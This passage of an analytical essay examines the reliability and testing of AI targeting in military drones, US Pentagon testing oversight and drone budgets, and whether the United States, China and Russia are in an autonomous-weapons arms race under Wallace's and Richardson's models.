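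Changes of place, as well as weather, can make detectors less accurate. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, tried to improve detectors that find cars in aerial photographs but do worse outside the region they were trained on. The team, which included US Army researchers, used an image generator to make labelled pictures of a new region. Training on these raised scores by 4 to 23 percent over detectors trained only on the old region. The method needs real photographs of the new region, each marked for whether it contains a vehicle. A military can collect those for a war it expects, but perhaps not for an unexpected one.

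### Deception, opacity and updates

An enemy can also cause a distribution shift on purpose. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used a computer to adjust the colours of a printed patch until a popular detector stopped recognising the person holding it. The patch cut the share of people detected to about a quarter. They needed access to the detector's internal numbers to design it. An enemy may sometimes get that access from wreckage, since the Molniya drones that Ukrainian investigators opened had unencrypted memory.

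Cruder tricks can also fool these systems. In the book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a trial by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Engineers spent six days tuning a system to detect approaching people while US Marines walked around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

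People fall for decoys too. Wooden replicas of Ukrainian rocket launchers drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles in 2022, according to The Washington Post. But a human guard would probably have noticed a moving box, and a trick that fools one copy of a detector will usually fool every other copy until someone updates the software.

Opacity makes such weaknesses hard to find in advance. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that scored well at recognising horses by relying on a source tag in the corner of many of the horse photographs. It passed its test because the test photographs carried the same tag. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. A tank detector could pass for equally bad reasons if testers draw their images from the same exercises as the training set. The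 researchers did find the flaw, using a method that highlights the pixels behind a decision, so opacity is a matter of degree.

Updates can break things that used to work. Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on drone photographs of Chinese cities. The detectors improved on aerial military images but got worse on ground-level ones. A test using only aerial images would have missed the decline. Retraining can overwrite an old ability while adding a new one because it changes the same numbers that the old ability depends on.

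### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that is rarely wrong about any one object can raise mostly false alarms if real targets are scarce. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military vehicles and the rest are cars, sheds, tractors and so on. The detector finds 95 percent of the military vehicles, or 95. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,900 objects, or 198. Only 95 of its 293 alarms, about 32 percent, are correct.

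In unfamiliar terrain the detector might find 80 of the 100 vehicles and wrongly flag 5 percent of the 9,900 other objects, or 495. The share of correct alarms would then fall to about 14 percent. A drone that attacked the first thing it flagged would hit the wrong object about six times in seven.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common the targets are. If half of the 10,000 objects were military vehicles, about 98 percent of the original detector's alarms would be right. A trial on a range crowded with tanks will therefore make the weapon look more reliable than it would be over farmland. For the same reason, commanders can reduce the share of false alarms by sending a weapon only to a small area that they know is full of enemy vehicles.

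Human review can help a great deal. Suppose a careful reviewer accepts 95 percent of correct alarms and 10 percent of false ones, while a hurried reviewer accepts 99 percent of correct alarms and 90 percent of false ones.

| Share of accepted alarms that are right | Familiar terrain | Unfamiliar terrain |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 32% | 14% |
| Careful reviewer | 82% | 61% |
| Hurried reviewer | 35% | 15% |

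Lack of time is one reason careful reviewers start to rush. At 30 seconds each, the 575 alarms in unfamiliar terrain would take nearly five hours to check. A reviewer with one hour would have about six seconds for each. The check also adds little when the reviewer sees only the same blurred image as the detector, because whatever fooled the software may fool the person too. Reviewers who check only alarms cannot find the vehicles the detector missed, and they cannot check the alarms either once jamming cuts the video link.

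### Why testing is hard

Rare failures take a lot of trials to rule out. If a weapon's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5 percent gives a useful rule:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

A hundred trials without an error are compatible with a failure rate of 3 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 trials would take about 3,000 trials without an error. Results from a forest don't carry over to a desert, and strictly speaking, the count starts over after each update. Engineers can run a detector on recorded footage thousands of times at little cost, which helps, but the footage can't include camouflage that the enemy hasn't invented yet.

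The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use, but an enemy looks for conditions in which the weapon fails. The American company Anduril sent about 40 of its Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. According to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*, the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare, and a person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone was having trouble with jamming at the time and that a later model fixed the problems. The drones' problem was navigation, but a targeting system faces the same kind of enemy.

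Realistic trials are scarce in peacetime. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many kinds of landscape but test it only in temperate Europe. If the developers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it can get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included the tropics. The retraining result of Liezenga and colleagues follows the same pattern.

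### The argument that rivals cut testing short

If testing is slow and expensive, a government in a hurry may do less of it. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, rejects the phrase "arms race" for military AI but thinks competition could still cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Learned systems fail in ways that only extensive, realistic testing will reveal.
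2. Such testing delays the date at which a weapon reaches the troops.
3. A government that fears its rival will get there first may consider the delay worse than some extra accidents.
4. The rival's government reasons in the same way, so both field less reliable weapons and neither gains a lasting lead.

The earlier parts of this section support the first step, and the second is true of almost any equipment. The third step is the weakest because it depends on how governments weigh an accident against a delay.

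In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled a similar idea mathematically, though for teams racing to build the first transformative AI rather than for weapons makers. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team that adds safety loses an equal amount of speed. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

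Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it on average. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which is worth about s − d. Accepting defeat is the better choice as long as s is no greater than d/e, so that is as much safety as the leader can afford:

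leader's safety = d / e (or 1, if d / e is greater than 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and disaster follows 80 percent of the time. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to 60 percent. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. In the full model, adding teams can raise the risk, and so can giving teams more information about each other's capabilities.

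The model assumes that making a system safer always slows development, that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. These assumptions fit autonomous weapons rather poorly. Militaries buy drones in batches year after year, and a rival that falls behind can catch up. Failures mostly hurt the side using the weapon or civilians near the target, although some could set off a wider conflict. A drone that hits the wrong targets is also a worse weapon, so reliability is part of capability. The model explains how hostility and a narrow lead can push sensible governments into taking risks they would all prefer to avoid, but it provides no estimate of how large this effect is for drones.

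The US military cut tests of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, to save time. If the Osprey descends too steeply, its rotors can sink into their own downwash and lose lift, a hazard called vortex ring state. Scharre cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that schedule pressure had led the programme to fly only 33 of 103 planned tests of this hazard. In April 2000 vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager later said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests.

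The pressure in that case came from a budget deadline, and no rival was racing the Americans to build a tiltrotor. The V-22 is therefore good evidence that militaries skip tests when they are in a hurry, but not that foreign competition causes the hurry. It also shows that a slow bureaucracy offers little protection against skipped tests, since the aircraft had been in development since the 1980s. Similarly, the F-35 programme took about 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet the fighter went into production before its first test flight.

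### Why militaries test anyway

Scharre grants that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to field robust equipment, and often accept extra weight or cost to get it. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon brought more than two dozen drone makers to Fort Benning in Georgia, where troops and officials tried out their products before the Pentagon placed orders, according to DefenseScoop (2026). *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Dawn, reported that after accidents with self-driving boats in 2025, the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software suppliers.

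The reply is stronger for failures that lose battles or kill the user's own troops than for failures that harm other people. In the earlier example of the detector in unfamiliar terrain, if every alarm led to a successful attack by a $500 drone, destroying 80 vehicles would take 575 drones, or about $3,600 per vehicle. That is a low price if the vehicles are tanks, but the other 495 drones would hit things that were not vehicles. A military could test this weapon thoroughly, learn exactly how often it errs and buy it anyway. Self-interest gives armies a reason to measure how often a weapon finds its targets, but much less reason to insist on a low rate of wrongful attacks.

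An army losing soldiers every day may also reasonably prefer an imperfect weapon now to a better one next year, and it can learn from each use. Ukraine tested a target-picking drone this way in strikes on Crimea, and Russia reportedly did the same with Molniya flights around Zaporizhzhia.

### American testing since 2025

The best evidence about testing comes from the United States. Much of it concerns the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee how the armed services test weapons under realistic conditions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and argued that redundant work in the office was slowing the delivery of weapons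 to troops.

The cuts reduced the office's authorised civilian posts from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of them. That works out to about two programmes per post before the cuts, nearly six just after them and about four by January.

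Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or kinds of warfare they knew little about, which they thought made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid some tests. Their office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026, according to a GAO count quoted in a letter signed by Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the testing office had also removed its public annual reports from its website.

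Other parts of the system also look weak. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) covered an earlier GAO review, which found that Pentagon policies did not fully follow good practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The two lawmakers said that by August 2026 the Pentagon had acted on none of GAO's 13 recommendations. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February.

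These figures cover independent oversight, not testing itself. The Army, Navy and Air Force run most trials themselves, and they may be running as many as before. The cuts also affected every kind of weapon, and Hegseth justified them by citing savings and speed, not a particular Chinese or Russian programme. The cuts fit the argument about haste fairly well, but they fit the argument about rivalry less clearly.

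Failed trials are easy to misread. Replicator, a Pentagon programme meant to counter China, had until August 2025 to deliver thousands of drones. That June, support boats were towing its self-driving boats out to sea off California when an operator on the dock accidentally unlocked one drone boat's autonomy software. The software was set to keep 80 metres away from other objects, and the boat sped off while still tied to its towboat, which capsized and threw the captain into the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, adds that the engineers then installed a physical button to prevent accidental commands. In July, one drone boat stalled during another test and a second crashed into it. By the deadline, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones rather than thousands.

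In November 2025 two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests in Florida. DroneXL (2025), a trade site, stressed that the Pentagon announced the purchase of up to $50 million more on the same day. Reuters described the purchase as part of a contract for testing, training and support, and could not determine how often Altius flights fail. Anduril called the crashes isolated examples across hundreds of tests. Trials are meant to find faults, and a programme that reported no failures would be more worrying. None of these accidents involved learned targeting, but they show that these systems still had basic problems with control and flight when the Pentagon was already trying to buy them in large numbers.

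Those numbers may soon grow much faster than the capacity to test. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the office that inherited Replicator, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to DroneXL. Its editor, Haye Kesteloo, doubts that the office has the staff or testing facilities to spend that much responsibly in a year.

Much less is publicly known about testing in China and Russia than in the United States. In 2021 an American government commission predicted that both countries would probably field AI systems with less rigorous testing than comparable American ones. This was one competitor's forecast about its rivals, and American officials who believe it have another reason to hurry.

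## What an arms race is and whether the major militaries are in one

In the strict sense, an arms race is an abnormally fast military build-up by two or more rivals, each reacting to the other, although the phrase appears in headlines about almost any military use of AI. If the United States is building drones mainly because China is, a deal with China could slow the build-up, but the same deal would change much less if the main reason is what drones have done in Ukraine.

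### Wallace's tests

The political scientist Michael Wallace proposed a definition in 1979 that is strict enough to check. As *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* summarises it, two countries are in an arms race if they pass three tests:

1. **Comparable strength.** The countries have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.
2. **Abnormal growth.** Both countries' military spending rises unusually fast at the same time. Growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation is normal. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent.
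3. **Rivalry as the cause.** The growth comes from the military competition itself and not from domestic forces unrelated to it.

A budget that grows 4.5 percent a year doubles in about 16 years. At 10 percent it doubles in about seven years, and at 25 percent in about three.

In a 1979 article, Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965 to see whether arms races lead to war. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Other scholars soon challenged the result. Paul Diehl measured build-ups differently in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. The answer depends a lot on how one measures a build-up, including a build-up of drones.

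The standard example of an arms race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. In 1909 the British Admiralty asked for six new battleships because it feared that Germany was secretly building faster, and Britain ended up ordering eight. Ministers defended the ships in Parliament by pointing to German shipyards, so the public record links Britain's shipbuilding to Germany's.

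Military spending on autonomy can grow without an arms race. An air force that retires crewed jets and buys uncrewed ones within its usual budget is modernising, even if it has a particular enemy in mind. American and Chinese companies that compete to build better AI for offices and factories are in a technology race, and most of the money in it isn't spent on weapons. A security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, doesn't require a surge in spending either. A navy that stations fifty cheap drone boats in a strait to deter an invasion may alarm its neighbour even if the boats add little to its budget.

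### Why Scharre saw no arms race in 2021

Paul Scharre applied Wallace's definition to military AI in 2021 and concluded that there was no arms race. The argument went roughly like this:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like a missile, so countries that adopt it are not necessarily arming.
2. The United States and China arguably do have comparable strength and closely linked defence policies.
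3. Their military spending on AI is far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.
4. Private companies spend much more on AI, but mostly not on weapons.

Scharre thought "security dilemma" described the situation better than "arms race". Scholars use different thresholds for an arms race, and some use none, but Scharre noted that most look for unusually rapid growth in spending or forces.

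The spending figure was good evidence in 2021, even though it is a share of the budget and Wallace's test concerns growth. Wallace's thresholds apply to a country's whole military budget. AI was 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, so doubling AI spending in a year would have raised the total by only 0.7 percent. Applying the 10 percent threshold to AI alone would make the test too easy to pass, because spending on almost any new technology grows faster than that from a small start.

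The comparison with electricity is less helpful for autonomous weapons than for AI in general. A loitering munition that picks its own targets is a weapon, and governments could count such munitions if the owners allowed it.

### From Replicator to a $54.6 billion request

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator programme in August 2023, with plans for thousands of cheap, expendable drones. She presented it as a way to overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Pentagon requested $500 million for the programme in fiscal year 2025, according to Task & Purpose. The exact number of drones delivered by the programme's August 2025 deadline is classified, according to DroneXL (2026).

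Defense One's opinion piece *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* attributes Replicator's shortfall to technical faults, high prices, a lack of software that could command large mixed swarms, and the absence of a dedicated budget line. In late 2025 the Pentagon folded the programme into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

The April 2026 request for DAWG was $54.6 billion, up about 24,000 percent from $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as probably the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. The increase is far above Wallace's threshold of 10 percent, which seems to settle whether the major militaries are in an arms race.

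But the two figures measure different things. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, maintenance and training, for the first time. The year before, that money was spread across many other parts of the budget. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) put the FY-26 request for autonomous and remotely operated systems at $13.4 billion. *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (DefenseScoop, 2026) adds $3.1 billion for defences against drones, for a total of $16.5 billion.

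Officials described the 2027 request as $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and logistics, plus $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The request was about three to four and a half times the previous year's, depending on how much of the $21 billion one includes. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the 240-fold rise in DAWG's own budget.

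Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives a breakdown of the $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 27% |
| Supplying troops under attack ("contested logistics") | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

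Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, which means getting uncrewed systems to work together, is clearly for autonomy. Other lines may also pay for some autonomous weapons, since the drones the Pentagon buys may choose their own targets and some defences against drones are autonomous weapons like the Phalanx gun. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports $1.2 billion for software and networking technology in the previous year's request, which is perhaps the closest match to the $4.5 billion. If the two categories are comparable, spending on the software would have nearly quadrupled.

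The Pentagon would also have had up to five years to spend the $53.6 billion, so the headline figure of $54.6 billion was not a plan for a single year's spending. Spread evenly, the $53.6 billion comes to $10.7 billion a year, less than the $13.4 billion the Pentagon had requested for 2026. The official who spoke to Task & Purpose expected more of the money to be spent in the early years, so the totals for those years would probably be above that average.

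### What Congress has enacted

Congress had enacted none of the increase by 5 December 2026. Hadley (2026) reported in *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* that a stopgap law had frozen the Pentagon's spending levels through 11 December.

Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion request was in the regular annual budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. The rest was to come from an unusual source, a budget procedure called reconciliation. It lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority, so the governing party can do it alone. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion for all its programmes through this procedure.

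That plan has largely collapsed. In the summer the House Budget Committee advanced a framework with only $60 billion for the Pentagon (Alabama Daily News, *Rogers backs smaller Pentagon funds in party-line bill*). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Senator Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, said Congress was out of time for reconciliation and expected a total defence budget closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

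The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill that would put $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them into the regular budget, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. The $3 billion is about a twentieth of what the Pentagon requested for DAWG, but 13 times what the office had in 2026. Congress has not passed the bill.

The Pentagon is meanwhile reorganising without waiting for funding. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's separate drone efforts under one four-star officer. An internal memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin work and 7 January for nominating its commander, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The new command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress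 doesn't grant it, the memo's plan is for Hegseth to delegate powers the Pentagon already has.

### China

Chinese military writers describe modern warfare as passing through three stages. Mechanised war depends on engines and armour, "informatized" war on networks and precision weapons, and "intelligentized" war on AI, which would help with everything from recognising targets to planning campaigns. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up developing uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities. These statements show that the leadership wants such weapons, but they don't show how many the armed forces have or how well the weapons work.

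China's military displayed uncrewed vehicles in Beijing on 3 September 2025, at a parade for the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War, including stealthy jets, helicopters, ground robots and very large submarine drones. Trucks carried many of them past the stands. The parade showed that China had built the vehicles, or at least realistic mock-ups, but not whether they select targets by themselves.

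China has worked on swarms for about a decade. In 2017 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together. In 2020 it released footage of a truck launching loitering munitions from a block of 48 tubes. The Jiutian, a large drone that its makers say can release smaller ones in flight, first flew in December 2025. None of this proves that the drones can coordinate in combat.

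Purchase records give a more systematic view. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched about 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI. These covered intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles. *Harnessed Lightning* estimates that the Chinese military was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, and perhaps as much as $2.7 billion. That was roughly 1 percent of China's official defence budget, close to Scharre's figure for the United States.

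A later CSET study found 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024. This count is about eight times the earlier one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies covered different lengths of time and collected their records differently. Both also relied on notices that the Chinese military chose to publish, which presumably exclude the most sensitive contracts.

China's total military spending is easier to follow, at least roughly. From 2019 to 2025, the government announced annual increases of 6.6 to 7.5 percent before inflation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated real growth of 7 percent in 2024, to $314 billion. The Pentagon believes that China spends 40 to 90 percent more than it announces. If the hidden part grows at about the same rate as the published part, the published growth rate is still about right even though the published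 total is too low. Growth at this rate is faster than Wallace's normal range but well short of 10 percent. China has also raised its military spending every year for three decades, mostly in step with its economy, so the increases do not look like a reaction to any recent American drone programme.

### Russia

Russian officials once said that robots would make up 30 percent of the country's military equipment by 2025. Nothing suggests that Russia came close to that share in tanks, ships or aircraft. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 turned Russia into one of the world's largest makers of cheap attack drones. Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces had received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. In November 2025 the defence ministry announced that a separate branch for uncrewed systems was operating, more than a year after Ukraine had created one.

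SIPRI estimated that Russia's military spending rose by 38 percent after inflation in 2024, to $149 billion. That increase is far above Wallace's threshold, but Russia was fighting the largest war in Europe since 1945. Governments at war nearly always spend much more, whatever their rivals elsewhere are doing.

Russian data is uneven in quality. Much of the defence budget is secret, and Russia publishes no figure for spending on autonomy, so estimates of it would be little better than guesses. Putin's drone total is a wartime claim that nobody outside the government can check. But outsiders probably know more about the electronics inside Russian drones than inside Chinese ones, because Ukrainian investigators regularly take wreckage apart, as they did with the Molniya.

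### Who is reacting to whom

Replicator is the clearest evidence that rivalry is driving an American programme, because Hicks named China as the reason for it. American commanders have also spoken of filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to slow a Chinese invasion. An earlier Pentagon strategy, the "Third Offset", began in 2014 and aimed to use robotics and AI to keep ahead of China and Russia.

There is also some evidence in the other direction. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a Center for a New American Security study of Chinese military writing, found that close attention to American programmes had shaped the Chinese military's early thinking about AI. The timing of the swarm tests is also suggestive. The Pentagon released 103 tiny drones from fighter jets in October 2016, and the Chinese flight with 119 came in June 2017. But the Chinese company had already flown 67 drones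 in 2016, so it may simply have been continuing its own work.

The public record contains nothing as direct as Britain's decision in 1909 to increase a particular weapons order because of what it believed its rival was building. Evidence of a similar decision could exist in classified files.

The American officials who presented the 2027 request talked mostly about current wars. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield", and Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers. Hegseth also cited Ukraine when he announced the new command, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Army Times (2026) also mentions Iran's drone attacks on American forces in the Persian Gulf as background. The United States modelled one of the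 resulting drones, the LUCAS, on the Shahed, which is made by Iran, a much weaker enemy.

What the Pentagon wants to buy also fits this explanation fairly well. The Army is spending $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones for combat units. Most drones at that price fly only a few kilometres, so they suit a land war like Ukraine's better than a fight across the Taiwan Strait. The $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack fits a Pacific war better, since American forces there would be far from home. US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, wants to use DAWG's resources partly against drug traffickers.

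Still, a general may study Ukraine in order to be ready for China. The Senate hearing in May at which lawmakers questioned the DAWG request also covered the contest between the United States and China to bring AI into warfare, according to The Cipher Brief. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* begins with the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, then criticizes the military for being slow to learn from recent battlefields. The Pentagon would probably still want most of these drones if China stopped building its own, because China would still be strong in ships and missiles and the example of Ukraine would remain.

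Companies also have an interest in the build-up. At the event where Hegseth announced the new command, the Pentagon named Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone maker Anduril, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI co-directors of a project on the future of war. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the government commission that warned in 2021 about Chinese and Russian military AI, and later founded a company that makes drones for Ukraine. These people may be right about the threat. Their positions show that industry has access to the Pentagon, but a record of lobbying that changed a particular budget line would be stronger evidence of influence.

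Talk of an arms race can help officials win money, which gives those asking for it a reason to describe a competition as closer and faster than it is. While arguing for more investment in 2018, Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was "not yet in it". Will Roper, who ran purchasing for the US Air Force, warned in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

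Domestic politics probably explains part of the size of the request. On 7 January 2026, President Trump announced that the military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion, citing "troubled and dangerous times", according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) of the Department of War, as the Pentagon now also calls itself. That was seven weeks before the war with Iran, so the war can't explain the overall target, although it may have strengthened the case for drones. Once a president sets a target that high, departments have to find ways to spend the money. Members of Congress also like spending that reaches their states. At a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), one senator looked forward to new drone designs from Oklahoma and California and components from New Hampshire and Florida.

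### The verdict on each test

| Wallace's test | United States and China | United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable strength | Yes | In nuclear weapons and cheap drones, but not overall |
| Total military spending growing by over 10% a year on both sides | No | Only Russia, which is at war |
| Rivalry as the main cause | Partly | Mostly no |

The United States and China meet the test of comparable strength more easily than they did in 2021. The United States spends about three times as much on its military as China, according to SIPRI, but a dollar buys more in China, and Chinese companies dominate the world market for small civilian drones. Russia's total military spending is less than a sixth of America's, but if Putin's figure for 2024 is even roughly right, the United States is catching up with Russia in cheap attack drones.

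By the growth test, the major militaries are not in an arms race for now. SIPRI estimated that American military spending rose by 5.7 percent in 2024, slightly more than Wallace's normal range. Bloomberg Government calculated that the 2027 request would have brought a 42 percent rise, which would easily have met the growth test on the American side. The drone money alone would have added about 3.5 to 5.5 percent to the whole budget, as much as the budget grows in a normal year. If Coons is right about the final total, the budget will stay about level with 2026. Scharre's point that military AI was too small to matter was correct in 2021, but it would have become much weaker if Congress had approved the request.

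Spending on drones alone is growing much faster than 10 percent a year in Russia and probably in the United States. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say with confidence how fast it is growing in China. Even if all three countries were above the threshold, this would be weaker evidence of an arms race than Wallace had in mind, for the same reason that early spending on computers or satellites was not proof of one.

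The test of causes is the hardest to judge. Rivalry with China clearly started Replicator, but Ukraine, Iran and a president's budget target seem to explain most of the jump in 2026. Russia is building up in response to its war with Ukraine. The competition between Russia and Ukraine in drones, jammers and guidance is the clearest case of two sides reacting to each other, sometimes within weeks. But they are adapting during a war, and Ukraine is not a major military power in the usual sense.

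So the three major militaries are not in an arms race in autonomous weapons by Wallace's definition. Under a looser definition that the strategist Colin Gray gave in 1971, rivals are in an arms race if they are rapidly increasing or improving their weapons while paying general attention to what the other side does. The United States and China probably are in an arms race by that definition, because improvement counts as well as growth, and rivalry doesn't have to be the main cause.

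Any test based on spending could also miss an arms race in cheap drones. The Army's 340,000 drones cost about $2,900 each, or around 0.1 percent of the American defence budget in total. A country could increase its stock of such weapons tenfold without visibly changing its total spending. Wallace's measure worked for battleships because building eight of them noticeably raised a navy's spending. For cheap drones, the number of weapons and the software inside them would be better measures, but the United States, China and Russia keep much of that information secret.

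## Why autonomous weapons might push rivals to race

Even if the major militaries are not in an arms race by a strict definition, autonomous weapons could help start one. Altmann and Sauer, who belong to a group of academics that campaigns for arms control of military robots, make perhaps the fullest case for this in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They think the weapons will make each side react more strongly to whatever the other builds. A simple model from a century ago shows why the strength of that reaction matters.

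### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a Quaker. While serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began to write the causes of war as equations. Suppose two countries have quantities of arms x and y. Richardson's model gives the rate at which each quantity changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here k is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, a is the burden of cost, which slows a country down as its own arsenal grows, and g is grievance, which would lead it to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. In the general model each country has its own three numbers. If the numbers are the same for both and the countries start level, arms stop growing when they reach g / (a − k), provided that a is larger than k. With a = 0.2 and g = 1, the results are:

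| Reaction (k) | Extra arms wanted for each extra unit the rival has (k/a) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Arms settle at 10 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | Arms settle at 20 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | Arms grow without limit |

The outcomes follow from the middle column. When k is 0.1, if one side adds an extra unit, the other adds half a unit in response, the first then adds a quarter, and the responses keep shrinking toward zero. When k is 0.25, each response is larger than the one before.

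Small changes matter most near the tipping point. Raising k from 0.15 to 0.19 increases the final level from 20 to 100. Lowering a from 0.2 to 0.16 with k at 0.15 has the same effect, so cheap drones could bring rivals closer to a race just by making arms less of a burden. More grievance raises the final level but can't cause unlimited growth by itself.

An arms race between two countries generally requires both to react strongly to each other. If one country has a k of 0.25 and the other only 0.1, their arms settle at 30 and 20. But three countries can race even if no two of them would race on their own. If every country has a k of 0.15, the arms of two countries settle at 20 each, while the arms of three grow without limit because each country reacts to two arsenals. The three-country case doesn't describe the United States, China and Russia very well, since China and Russia are not arming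 mainly against each other.

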